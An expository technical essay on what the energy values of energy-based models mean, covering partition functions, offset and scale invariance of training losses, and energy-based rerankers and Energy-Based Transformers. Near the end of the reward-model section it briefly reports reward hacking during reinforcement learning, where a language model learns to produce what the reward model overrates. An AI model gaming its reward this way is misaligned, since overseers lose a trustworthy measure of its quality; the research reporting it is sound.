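# What the energy values of energy-based models can and cannot justify

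## Energies, the partition function and the questions a model can answer

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that scores how well things fit together. Given a photograph and the label "truck", it returns a number, the energy of that pair, and a lower number means a better fit. The model's answer to a question is the candidate with the lowest energy. Some energy-based models score an input alone and are meant to give low energy to inputs like those in the training data.

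The vocabulary of energy-based models comes from statistical physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann, studying gases at a steady temperature, found the formula that makes low-energy states more probable than high-energy ones. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the formula, but a neural network's energy is not a physical quantity and has no unit. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) described many existing methods as energy-based models, from support vector machines to speech recognisers, and later papers still use its terms.

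People now use energies to choose among candidate solutions to a problem, to rate mutations in proteins and to flag unfamiliar images. In all these uses, whether an energy value shows more than that one candidate beat another depends on how the model was trained. A very low energy indicates high confidence, or a better answer than the one to some other question, only if training gave it that meaning, and training often does less than readers assume.

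### From energies to probabilities

The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs distribution:

P(y | x) = exp(−βE(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a candidate answer and E(x, y) is their energy. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities. When β is close to zero, all answers are nearly equally probable, and when it is very large, almost all the probability goes to the answer with the lowest energy. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of exp(−βE(x, y′)) over every possible answer y′, or an integral if the answers are continuous. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

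LeCun and colleagues give two warnings about the formula. First, the sum must be finite. If the answer can be any real number and the energy never exceeds some fixed value, Z is infinite and the probabilities do not exist. Second, the formula adds no information. It turns any three numbers into three fractions that sum to one, and whether those fractions are good estimates depends on how training produced the energies.

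### Two sums with the same name

The letter Z stands for two different sums. Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers to one input x, so each input has its own. The other, Z, is the sum over all possible inputs, or over all pairs of input and answer, so a model has only one. Calculating the probability of the label "truck" for a given photograph requires Z(x), while calculating the probability of the photograph itself requires the sum over all possible photographs.

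With six labels, Z(x) has six terms and is easy to compute. It can be hard to compute when an answer has many parts, because it has one term for every possible answer. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), the answers are continuations of a text, each 40 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), from a vocabulary of 50,096, so Z(x) has about 10^188 terms. If the energy is a sum of terms that each link neighbouring parts of a chain, an algorithm can still get the exact total quickly by sharing work between candidates. But *Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) proves that computing Z(x) is NP-hard when the answers are cycles through a set of points, so a similar shortcut is unlikely there. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

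Ordinary language models avoid the large sum by normalising over one token at a time. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the number of terms required for a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens. Normalising at each position requires V × T terms, while normalising over whole texts requires V to the power T. For the 40-token continuations, that is about two million terms against 10^188.

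The sum over all inputs is usually harder to compute. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) calls it an intractable integral over the whole input space for all but the simplest energies. Even a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^2466 possible values. A training method based on likelihood cannot leave Z out. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with a bell curve of unknown width σ, whose energy is x²/2σ². Widening the curve lowers the energy of every data point, so a method that only lowered energies would widen it indefinitely. The partition function, √(2πσ²), grows with the width, so including it prevents this.

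In *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, Lin and McCarthy (2022) constructed a case in which no general method can compute Z. Their model scores strings of zeros and ones of any length. A string of length n gets a weight, exp(−E), of 1/3^(n+1), and these weights sum to exactly 1 over all strings. A string that records a complete run of a chosen computer program, from start to halt, gets a bonus k added to its weight. Checking a single string is quick. But Z equals 1 + k if the program ever halts and 1 if it does not, so a general method for computing Z would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. They also prove that no algorithm, even one that uses random sampling, can guarantee an estimate within a fixed factor of Z for every model of this kind. Sampling methods do give usable estimates for many better-behaved models. Lin and McCarthy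 also note that deciding which of two given strings has the larger weight does not require Z.

### Four questions

That last point is the core of the case for leaving energies unnormalised. LeCun and colleagues list four kinds of question that someone might put to a model:

- Decision: which answer fits this input best? A robot has to steer left, steer right or go straight. Training must give the correct answer the lowest energy, and the other energies do not matter as long as they are higher.
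- Ranking: does this answer or that one fit the input better? Here the whole order has to be right, including the order among the losers.
- Detection: does this answer fit the input at all? A face detector compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold, so energies must rise steadily as images look less like a face.
- Conditional probability: how probable is each answer? This matters when the output goes to a human decision-maker or into another system. In their slides on the tutorial, LeCun and colleagues put the demand on training as "differences of energies must be just so".

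Detection requires energy levels (the energies of single candidates) to be comparable across images. Conditional probabilities depend instead on energy gaps, the differences in energy between candidates for the same input, and are correct only if those gaps are the right size. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

LeCun and colleagues' tutorial describes energies as "uncalibrated", meaning that their units are arbitrary. The scales of two separately trained models may not match, so adding or comparing their energies has no clear meaning. According to LeCun and colleagues, the only consistent remedy is to turn each model's energies into a normalised distribution over all possible outputs. They advise against this when the application does not require it, because normalising restricts the energy functions a designer can use and requires a sum that may be infeasible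 to compute.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, defend a recent family of models in much the same way, arguing that most applications only compare the relative likelihood of samples. This defence is sound for decisions and rankings, but it does not cover a person who receives one answer with its energy and has to decide whether to act on it. That case is close to the tutorial's own example of when probabilities are necessary.

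### Two questions and thirteen candidates

A small calculation shows how misleading the winning answer's energy can be. Suppose there are two questions, each with three candidate answers, and β = 1.

| | Energies | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −12, −10, −9 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Question 2 | −20, −19.9, −19.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
| Question 1 with ten more rivals | −12, −10, −9, and ten at −11 | 0.21, 0.03, 0.01, and 0.08 each |

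For question 1, the runner-up has exp(−2) = 0.135 times the winner's weight and the third candidate has exp(−3) = 0.050 times. The three weights add up to 1.185 times the winner's, so the winner's probability is 1/1.185 = 0.84. The winner of question 2 has an energy eight units lower but less than half the probability of question 1's winner, because its rivals' energies are almost as low as its own. Miranda would rather call minus the energy a "confidence score", meaning that it shows how confident the model is. That name is fair for comparing candidates for one question, but between these two winners, the one with the higher score has the lower probability.

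If ten rivals with energy −11 are added to question 1, the winner's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.21. Its energy is still −12, which is 2 and 3 below the energies of its old rivals, and its odds against the old runner-up are still about 7.4 to 1. The gap to the nearest rival does not determine the probability either. With a single newcomer at −11 the winner would have a probability of 0.64, and with ten it has 0.21, although the gap is 1 in both cases. A Gibbs probability depends on the energies of all the candidates, so if a system scores only a handful of the possible answers, its probabilities apply only within that handful.

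### The offset-and-scale test

More generally, we can replace every energy E(x, y) with aE(x, y) + b(x) and check which statements are still true. The scale a is any positive number, and the offset b(x) can vary between inputs but is the same for all candidates for one input.

Adding a constant to all the energies, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not reorder them, so the model's choices and rankings stay the same. The added constant also leaves the gaps between energies unchanged, because it cancels when one energy is subtracted from another, but rescaling multiplies the gaps. Both operations change the energy levels themselves. For example, adding 10 to all the energies of question 2 gives −10, −9.9 and −9.8. Every probability stays the same, but question 1 now has the lower winning energy. Doubling the energies of question 1 raises its winner's probability from 0.84 to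 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.63, though the winner does not change. A gap of 2 therefore means little unless β is also stated.

When a model assigns energies to inputs alone, the inputs are themselves the candidates, so the offset must be one constant for the whole model. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that such a constant does not change the order of the inputs. It also does not change the energy difference between two inputs, just as the offset does not change the difference between two answers when the candidates are answers.

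Marín (2026) shows in *ZeroPoint* that the offset b(x) does not change the common training objectives but does affect detection. The factor exp(−βb(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs formula, and the objectives depend only on differences between energies at the same input, so training does not constrain b(x). A detector that rejects an input when its lowest energy exceeds a threshold therefore depends on b(x), which the objective does not control.

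Normalising over the listed answers doesn't show whether any of them is good, because the probabilities must sum to one even when every answer is bad. In Marín's example, a request about an alarm comes with three unsuitable options, and the ordinary Gibbs formula gives each a probability of about 0.33. ZeroPoint, a small model that picks an option for a piece of text, adds an "empty answer", meaning that no option fits, and fixes that answer's energy at zero for every input. On the alarm request, it gives the empty answer a probability of 1.00. Fixing this energy means that the energies can no longer be shifted by an arbitrary offset. Their scale is still arbitrary, and they have meaning only relative to the temperature.

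A reference level such as the fixed zero is useful when training includes cases on both sides of it, and those cases matter more than the fixed zero itself. Marín trained several output layers on the same text encoder. The version with the fixed zero was correct in 69.7% of decisions, and one with an ordinary learned "reject" class was correct in 69.6%. A version trained only on examples with a fitting option was correct in 61.3%.

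"No option fits" is also a narrower finding than "this input is unfamiliar". An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data. An early version of ZeroPoint scored 0.61 at telling OOD film reviews and newsgroup posts from familiar inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate measure, distance from the training data, scored 1.00.

### What training fixes

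These results hold because training constrains the energies only through the loss, the quantity it minimizes. If a change to the energies leaves the loss the same, training cannot rule it out. Four common losses differ considerably in which changes they leave open.

| Loss | Depends on | Fixes | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (hinge) loss | Gap between the correct answer and the lowest wrong one | That the correct answer wins by at least a margin m | Gaps beyond m; an offset for each input |
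| Cross-entropy over answers | All gaps for one input | Gaps, as log-odds between answers | An offset for each input |
| Pairwise loss | Gap between two compared answers | Gaps, as log-odds of being preferred | An offset for each input |
| Full joint likelihood | Energies of all pairs of input and answer | Gaps within and across inputs | One constant for the whole model |

The hinge loss is max(0, m + E(correct) − E(lowest wrong)). It is zero whenever the gap between the two energies is at least m. Gaps of m and fifty times m therefore give the same loss, which provides no basis for reading the larger gap as greater certainty. The square-square loss, which LeCun and colleagues also describe, constrains the energies themselves as well as the gap. It penalises the correct answer for any energy above zero and the lowest wrong answer for any energy below m, but it suits only energies that cannot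 go below zero, such as distances.

Cross-entropy over answers is minus the logarithm of the Gibbs probability of the correct answer. LeCun and colleagues tried it on a toy task, learning to square a number, with an energy that measured the distance between the outputs of two small networks. After training, the energy for each input was lowest at the correct answer. But adding the same constant to the energies of all answers for an input leaves the loss unchanged, so the lowest energy may differ from one input to another. They conclude that one cannot judge an answer's quality from its energy without considering the energies of all the other answers.

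Reward models, which score a language model's responses, are normally trained with pairwise losses, and the reward serves as the negative of the energy. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, since both produce the same preferences. So a high reward is no evidence that a response is good. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the loss concerns only which of two responses to a prompt should score higher.

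Unlike the other three losses in the table, the joint likelihood has a single Z that covers all inputs. Adding an offset to one input's energies would therefore change that input's probability and the loss. This provides a basis for comparing energies across inputs, but it requires computing the harder of the two sums.

A quantity that the loss leaves free can still hold information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the prompt's average reward on a separate set of responses, which removes much of the prompt's level but keeps the ranking within each prompt. With the subtraction, the average helpfulness of the selected responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell for all six open reward models in the main comparison. It fell by between 0.15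 and 0.33 points for the three models trained only on pairwise comparisons, so their levels held information even though the loss did not require it.

That finding comes from particular models and data, and it might not hold for another reward model. Including the level in the loss is more dependable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model to match each prompt's average rating as well. Its selections were 0.118 points better than those of a matched model without that target, even though it ranked responses within a prompt slightly less accurately (0.753 against 0.761).

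### When a gap is a log-odds

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two Gibbs probabilities gives

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = β(E(x, y₂) − E(x, y₁))

Because Z(x) cancels, an energy gap can give the odds between two answers even when no one can compute the probability of either. These odds always hold for the model's own Gibbs distribution. They describe how often y₁ is right only if the training loss ties gaps to frequencies and β has the value used in training. Cross-entropy and joint likelihood are such losses, but the hinge loss is not, and LeCun and colleagues add that common approximations to the likelihood also produce gaps that are not likelihood ratios. A pairwise loss gives the odds that a rater prefers one response to another, though both may be wrong. With β = 1, a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the rater prefers the first response.

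Even a model trained with the right loss can give misleading odds. Cross-entropy pushes the energies of wrong answers upwards without limit, though with less and less force, so a model that already fits its training examples can keep widening its energy gaps until its odds are overconfident. The property to check is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers that get 80% confidence should be right. The same caution applies to ordinary classifiers, where the energy of a class is minus its logit, the raw output for that class before conversion into a probability.

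For reward models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer wherever a system uses the score as confidence, for instance to decide whether an output is safe to release. Such a correction can be very small. Marín refitted only two numbers, the temperature and the weight of the empty answer, on 982 held-out lists, and ZeroPoint's average calibration error fell from 3.7% to 1.7%. Refitting β alone can also correct a wrong scale, but it cannot recover a missing offset, because the offset does not affect the Gibbs probabilities.

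## Picking among written solutions with an energy-based reranker

A language model that gets a maths problem wrong on one attempt often gets it right on another. If it writes 256 solutions, at least one is probably correct, but it is hard to tell which. Reranking addresses this by scoring a finite set of candidates made by another model and keeping the one with the best score. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reranker called EORM (Energy Outcome Reward Model), which gives each written solution an energy and keeps the solution with the lowest.

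Using energies to choose among generated texts predates today's reasoning models. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* multiplies a language model's probability for a text by exp(−E), so the energy only corrects the language model. One way to use such a model is to draw several texts and resample them according to their energies. For machine translation, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Reranking*, trained an energy to be low for translations that scored well against a human reference, then used it to choose among a translation system's samples. EORM similarly chooses among solutions to maths problems, but doesn't use the probability the language model gave each one.

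### One energy for a whole solution

EORM takes a problem and one proposed solution as a single text. The solution is a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its final answer. A special token is added to the front of the text, and a two-layer Transformer encoder combines information from all the tokens. A small network then turns the vector at the special token's position into one number, the energy, which scores the solution as a whole and not its individual steps.

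Five language models wrote about 15 million training solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each solution's label records whether its final answer was right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out counts as correct. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The solutions are grouped by problem, and training compares every correct solution in a group with every wrong one. Writing y₊ for a correct solution and y₋ for a wrong one, the loss for one problem is the average over all such pairs of

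log(1 + exp(E(y₊) − E(y₋)))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, with energies in place of rewards. If the correct solution has energy −3 and the wrong one −1, the pair's loss is 0.13. With equal energies it is 0.69, and with the energies swapped it is 2.13. The gradient with respect to the energies is about seven times larger for the swapped pair than for the correctly ordered one, so training mostly corrects pairs that EORM still ranks in the wrong order.

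Training skips any group whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, because it contains no pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. EORM therefore learns nothing from a problem that every language model failed, and it isn't trained to give high energies to a whole set of bad solutions.

### Why the winners of two problems are not comparable

The loss contains only differences between energies for the same problem. As in the offset-and-scale test, an offset b added to all of one problem's energies cancels in every pair:

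(E(y₊) + b) − (E(y₋) + b) = E(y₊) − E(y₋)

Each problem can therefore have its own offset without any change in the loss.

For example, suppose problems A and B each have a correct solution with energy −3 and a wrong one with energy −1. Adding 50 to both of B's energies gives 47 and 49. The reranker still picks the correct solution to B, and the loss doesn't change. But someone who read the energies as grades would now conclude that the solution chosen for B was far worse than the one chosen for A.

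The gap between two solutions to the same problem does have a meaning. Let p be the probability that a solution is correct, judging by what EORM can detect in the text. Every training pair contains exactly one correct solution. If the two solutions' chances of being correct are independent, the loss pushes their energy gap towards the difference between their log-odds. The ideal energy is then

E = −log(p / (1 − p)) + b(problem)

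and the training data do not determine b. A gap of 2 fits a pair of solutions with an 88% and a 50% chance of being correct. It fits a pair with chances of 12% and 2% just as well. In both cases EORM should keep the first solution, but in the second case that solution is probably wrong.

The training loss does not determine the probability distribution that Jiang and colleagues define. Their formula gives the probability of a solution as exp(−E(y))/Z, with a single Z that sums over all possible chains of thought. Under this formula, a lower energy would mean a more probable solution, even across different problems. But training never computes Z. Adding 50 to the energy of every solution to B would leave the loss unchanged, yet it would divide the probability of each of those solutions, relative to those for A, by about 5 × 10²¹.

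Jiang and colleagues use the formula only to show that the lowest-energy candidate in a set is also the most probable. A separate Z(x) for each problem would give the same result and match the training better. They add that the differences in energy among the candidates matter more than the absolute energies, and they leave turning energies into meaningful confidence estimates to future work.

Energy levels could still be informative by accident, as the reward levels in *Poolwise* were. *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning* (Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a similar reranker, which ranked candidates by the average energy of five scorers trained with the same pairwise loss. The paper plots the winning candidate for each problem by its average energy and by how much the scorers disagreed about it. On GSM8K,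 the wrong winners were scattered among the right ones, so a low winning energy did not identify the problems that the system had solved.

Manchingal and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the five energies and use it to decide when to trust an answer. This measure has the same weakness as the energy level. Because the scorers are trained separately, each can have its own offset for each problem. Two scorers could give the same energy gaps between solutions but differ by 50 in level, which the standard deviation would count as strong disagreement. Measuring how much the gaps differ between scorers would avoid this.

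The standard deviation helped on only some tasks. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under a budget and other rules, declining to answer 40% of the problems raised the share of fully valid plans from 28.0% to 36.7%. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the standard deviation scored 0.44 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Manchingal and colleagues suggest that it works better where software can check the rules. The free offsets may also explain part of the difference.

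### How well EORM picks

In the main tests, EORM chose one of 256 solutions to each problem. With solutions from Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, it reached 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH, compared with 76.6% and 28.9% for the language model alone. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of EORM without any solutions from the language model being tested. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH, in percent.

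| Source of solutions | Alone | With EORM trained on other models' solutions only | With EORM trained on all five models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 / 2.5 | 38.5 / 7.8 | 75.6 / 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 / 12.9 | 76.0 / 23.0 | 91.0 / 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 / 36.2 | 81.6 / 41.7 | 84.2 / 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 / 28.9 | 76.6 / 51.6 | 90.7 / 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 / 63.4 | 90.2 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 65.8 |

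Much of the gain depends on EORM being trained on solutions from the same language model. Without them, the gain on GSM8K shrinks by 15 points for Mistral and disappears for Llama 3. Jiang and colleagues describe a rise from 42.9% for Llama 3, but that figure is Mistral's. Since the test problems are new to EORM in both versions, the energy must depend partly on traits of particular language models, such as their typical mistakes or style. A user who switches to a new language model should expect results closer to those in the middle column.

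The paper also compares EORM with versions of the same base models that other researchers had trained further on mathematics. EORM scored highest in eight of ten comparisons. The exceptions were MATH with Mistral, where WizardMath reached 55.4% against EORM's 48.8%, and GSM8K with DeepSeekMath, where a version trained by reinforcement learning reached 88.2% against EORM's 84.2%. Some of EORM's wins were narrow, such as 90.7% against 90.3% for Llama 3 on GSM8K.

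These comparisons show that a system with 256 attempts and a reranker can compete with a better-trained language model, but not how much the energy contributes, because the table has no result for a majority vote over the same 256 solutions. Majority voting can be hard to beat. In Manchingal and colleagues' tests, with 32 candidates per problem, it reached 97.3% on GSM8K, against 97.0% for their trained scorer. The scorer did better on MuSR (67.7% against 64.4%) and much better on programming problems (88.6% against 36.4%), where voting is less useful because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

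Jiang and colleagues then tested EORM on problems it had not trained on, from two American competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC), the SAT and the Chinese Gaokao. EORM chose among 64 solutions. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 49.9% with Llama 3, and from 61.1% to 74.3% with Qwen 2.5. The closest competitor with Qwen was TTRL, which continues to train the language model on the test questions. It averaged 73.5%. With Llama 3, TTRL did better than EORM on AMC, scoring 32.5% to EORM's 28.9%.

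The AIME results are based on very few problems. With Llama 3, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one problem out of 30 to three. When both the problems and the language model were new to EORM, the average gains were much smaller, at 3.3 points for each of the two language models. So the energy is still useful on unfamiliar problems, but most of the benefit again came from using a familiar language model to write the solutions.

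### A worked case with printed energies

Jiang and colleagues illustrate what EORM has learned with two responses to a GSM8K question, one from EORM and one from an ordinary outcome reward model, and give an energy for each. They describe this as EORM identifying specific logical errors in intermediate steps.

The two energies show only which response EORM ranks higher and by how much. Comparing them is fair because both responses answer the same question. But each energy is a single number for the whole text, so it cannot show which step affected it. The same kind of result could come from the faulty step, an unlikely final answer or a phrase that often accompanies mistakes. To show that the error caused the high energy, one could correct only that step and check whether the energy falls, then make a harmless change of similar size and check that the energy does not fall.

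The printed values also cannot serve as a reference for other questions, whose energies may have a different offset.

### What happens as the pool grows

Adding candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the scorer assigns a very low energy. Choosing the lowest energy selects for both real quality and scoring errors in a candidate's favor, and the largest of these errors grow with the size of the pool.

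Suppose that 70% of a language model's solutions to a problem are correct, 29% are wrong and get higher energies than the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but get the lowest energies. The scorer then picks a correct solution whenever the pool has at least one correct solution and none of the wrong, low-energy ones. For a pool of N solutions, the probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.29^N.

| Pool size | Chance that the pick is correct |
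|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

The scorer ranks almost every pair of solutions correctly, so reranking improves the choice from a small pool. A large pool nearly always contains one of the rare wrong solutions that the scorer rates above the correct ones, and the reranker always picks it.

In an example from *Generative Verifiers*, a solution to a GSM8K question overlooks the word "each" and reaches a wrong total through otherwise sensible steps. A reward model that outputs a score directly, as EORM does, missed the error. A verifier that first wrote out its reasoning gave the solution a score of only 0.0015.

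EORM's average accuracy kept improving as its pool of solutions grew, so over the pool sizes that Jiang and colleagues tried, the extra correct solutions helped more than the extra deceptive ones hurt. Accuracy may still have fallen on some individual problems, and the result is for solutions from language models whose solutions EORM had trained on.

Other scorers have done worse than picking at random. Manchingal and colleagues had Skywork-Reward, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, choose among 32 candidate solutions to each GSM8K problem. Its picks were correct 82.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for random picks. A score unrelated to correctness would have matched the random picks, so Skywork-Reward's highest scores must have favoured wrong solutions on these problems. The same model beat random picks on stories (62.3% against 56.3%) and on programming (70.5% against 46.6%), so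 success in one domain did not guarantee success in another. The experiment used a single pool size, so it does not show how the harm grows with pool size.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) reports a related result for the same version of Skywork-Reward. On a benchmark of helpful responses, the model ranked the better of two responses higher in 76.4% of cases. When it had to rank the best response above every inferior one in a list, it succeeded in only 61.6%. Each additional response adds another chance of error, so accuracy on pairs overstates how often a reranker finds the best answer in a pool.

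Some of these errors come from shortcuts in the training data. Manchingal and colleagues found that their first scorer for programming problems had learned to recognise which language model wrote the code. Swapping the style of the code confirmed this, and retraining the scorer's last layers removed the preference. They trace the shortcut to formatting, since each language model structures its code differently. On logic puzzles, the language models differed even more in accuracy, but their written reasoning looked similar and the scorer learned no such shortcut. In another test, a scorer trained on GSM8K picked correct solutions to 65.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, while random picks reached 68.4%. Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to the scorer learning formatting instead of reasoning. The difference is only about 14 problems in 500, but a useful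 scorer should have done much better than random.

Adding candidates to the pool can also lower the winning energy, but can never raise it. The lowest-energy solution out of 256 will therefore usually have a lower energy than the lowest-energy solution out of 64, even if both are equally likely to be correct, so winning energies from pools of different sizes are not comparable, even for the same problem. Before relying on a reranker, it makes sense to measure its accuracy with the pool size and language model it will be used with, and to compare it with random picks and a majority vote.

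### An energy over the reward itself

Lochab and Zhang mainly propose a different way of using energies to make selection more reliable. Their Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) assigns energies to possible reward scores for a single response, whereas EORM assigns them to solutions. For example, if an ordinary reward model gives a response a score of 1.4, EBRM uses that model's internal representation of the response to assign an energy to 1.4 and every other score, such as 0.9 or −2. The score with the lowest energy replaces the original one.

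The partition function is an integral over a single number, the reward, instead of a sum over all possible texts, so approximating it numerically takes little computation once the model is trained. Lochab and Zhang tried training by likelihood with an approximate partition function, but the results were unstable or poor. They switched to a contrastive method, in which the model learns to distinguish a plausible score from 768 random alternatives scattered around it.

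The plausible scores come from the original reward model, since human raters only recorded which of two responses they preferred. Lochab and Zhang first removed the roughly 25% of the data where the reward model's scores contradicted the human preference, then added a little noise to the remaining scores so that EBRM would not treat them as exact. To score a new response, EBRM starts from the original reward if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random value in that range. It then adjusts the score in up to 50 small steps towards lower energy.

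One example is a request for a speech on why one gender is superior. The original reward model scored the speech 10.59 and a polite refusal 7.10. After the correction, the speech scored 0.49 and the refusal 6.46, which matches the human preference for the refusal.

EBRM raised the average score of a small reward model with 44 million parameters from 42.7% to 46.0% on one benchmark. The largest gain was in choosing the less harmful of two responses, from 52.1% to 58.1%. On a second benchmark the average rose from 55.1% to 56.2%, though accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. For Skywork-Reward, which was already much stronger, the averages rose by less than 0.3 points on both benchmarks.

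Lochab and Zhang also used the corrected rewards to train a language model by reinforcement learning. This selects more strongly than reranking because the language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. The reward can then keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. To detect it, Lochab and Zhang scored the responses with a larger reward model that took no part in the training. Training with EBRM delayed reward hacking and reached higher peak quality than training with the original reward model, but every method they tried eventually led to reward hacking.

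EBRM's energies describe how plausible a score is for a given response, not how good the response is. As with EORM, training does not fix the energies' offset, and in EBRM each response has its own. Comparing two responses therefore requires the scores EBRM chose for them, not their energies.

The shape of the energy curve is more informative than its level, because adding a constant to every energy leaves the shape unchanged. A narrow valley means that only a small range of scores is plausible, and Lochab and Zhang interpret a wide one as a sign of ambiguous preferences. But the training scores come from the original reward model, so a narrow valley may only mean that this model's score is easy to predict. Lochab and Zhang's figures for the small reward model show how inaccurate an easily predicted score can be. The variances below come from one group of prompts in each category, while the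 accuracies cover the whole category.

| Category | Variance of plausible rewards | Pairs that EBRM ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.14 | 78.2% |
| Reasoning | 1.58 | 68.5% |
| Safety | 1.86 | 42.4% |
| Difficult chat | 1.18 | 35.5% |

EBRM's energy valley was narrowest, indicating the most certainty about the score, in the category where it ranked the fewest pairs correctly, and widest where it ranked the most. Anyone who used the valley's width to measure confidence in the ranking would have trusted the ranking most on difficult chat, where it was less accurate than chance.

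## Self-verification in Energy-Based Transformers

EORM judges solutions that a separate language model wrote, whereas an Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) uses one energy function both to produce candidates and to judge them. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues introduced the design in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. They use "self-verification" to mean making several attempts at a prediction and keeping the one with the lowest energy. They also treat the energy as a sign of how uncertain the model is. Self-verification compares energies within one context, but measuring uncertainty requires comparing them between contexts, which EBT training supports far less.

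### From noise to a prediction

An ordinary language model reads a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An EBT reads the text together with a candidate prediction and outputs one number, the energy of the pair. In the language experiments, the candidate is itself a full set of next-token probabilities, one for each of 50,277 tokens. To continue "The quick brown", the model works like this:

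1. It draws a random candidate, which favours no sensible word.
2. It computes the energy of this candidate together with the text.
3. It computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the candidate would raise the energy fastest, and moves the candidate the opposite way.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times. If the descent goes well, most of the probability ends up on plausible words such as "fox".
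5. It does all of this again from other random candidates and keeps the final candidate with the lowest energy.

Each move follows the rule

ŷᵢ₊₁ = ŷᵢ − α∇E(x, ŷᵢ)

where x is the text, ŷᵢ is the candidate after i steps, ∇E is the gradient with respect to the candidate and α is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed during the descent. For video, the candidate is a numerical encoding of the next frame, and for image denoising it is a cleaned-up picture.

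The language models assign an energy to a whole set of word probabilities, not to a single word. The model's probability for "fox" is one entry in the final candidate set. Applying the Gibbs formula to the energies would give the probability of one set relative to another, not the probability of "fox".

### The case for a single network

Gladstone and colleagues start from the idea that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, but finding the path may take a long search. They also expect a learned check to work better on unfamiliar inputs, since the test for a valid path is the same in a larger maze.

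When the verifier is a separate model, the generator can produce outputs that the verifier wrongly rates highly. An EBT generates its predictions by following the verifier's gradient, and Gladstone and colleagues argue that this coupling solves the problem. An EBT also needs no reward model or labels for right and wrong solutions, and it can check every token or frame, whereas EORM scores only finished solutions. Because the energy is available at each step, a system could stop early on easy predictions and continue on hard ones. This would be most useful for video, because an ordinary Transformer that predicts a frame provides no measure of its uncertainty.

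The maze example is less helpful for language. A maze has rules that determine whether a path is valid, but no such rules determine which word comes next, and an EBT has to learn its check from the same text that it learns to predict. Using one network to both generate and check candidates also makes the check less independent. Candidates move toward low energy, so an error in the energy that attracts a candidate also helps that candidate win the final comparison.

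### What the loss leaves free

Each training step runs the descent, compares the final candidate with the true next token or frame, and adjusts the network's weights so that the next descent ends closer to the truth. For text, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the final candidate gives to the true token. The version that Gladstone and colleagues built for self-verification uses only the final candidate in its loss. A simpler version, which they used for many of the scaling experiments, also scores the earlier candidates. In both versions, the energy affects the loss only through its gradient, because the gradient is what moves the candidates.

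An offset has no gradient with respect to the candidate:

∇[E(x, ŷ) + b(x)] = ∇E(x, ŷ)

Adding 50 to every energy for "The quick brown" therefore doesn't change any step, the final candidate or the loss. As with EORM, the offset doesn't affect which attempt is chosen, but it means that energies for different texts can't be compared.

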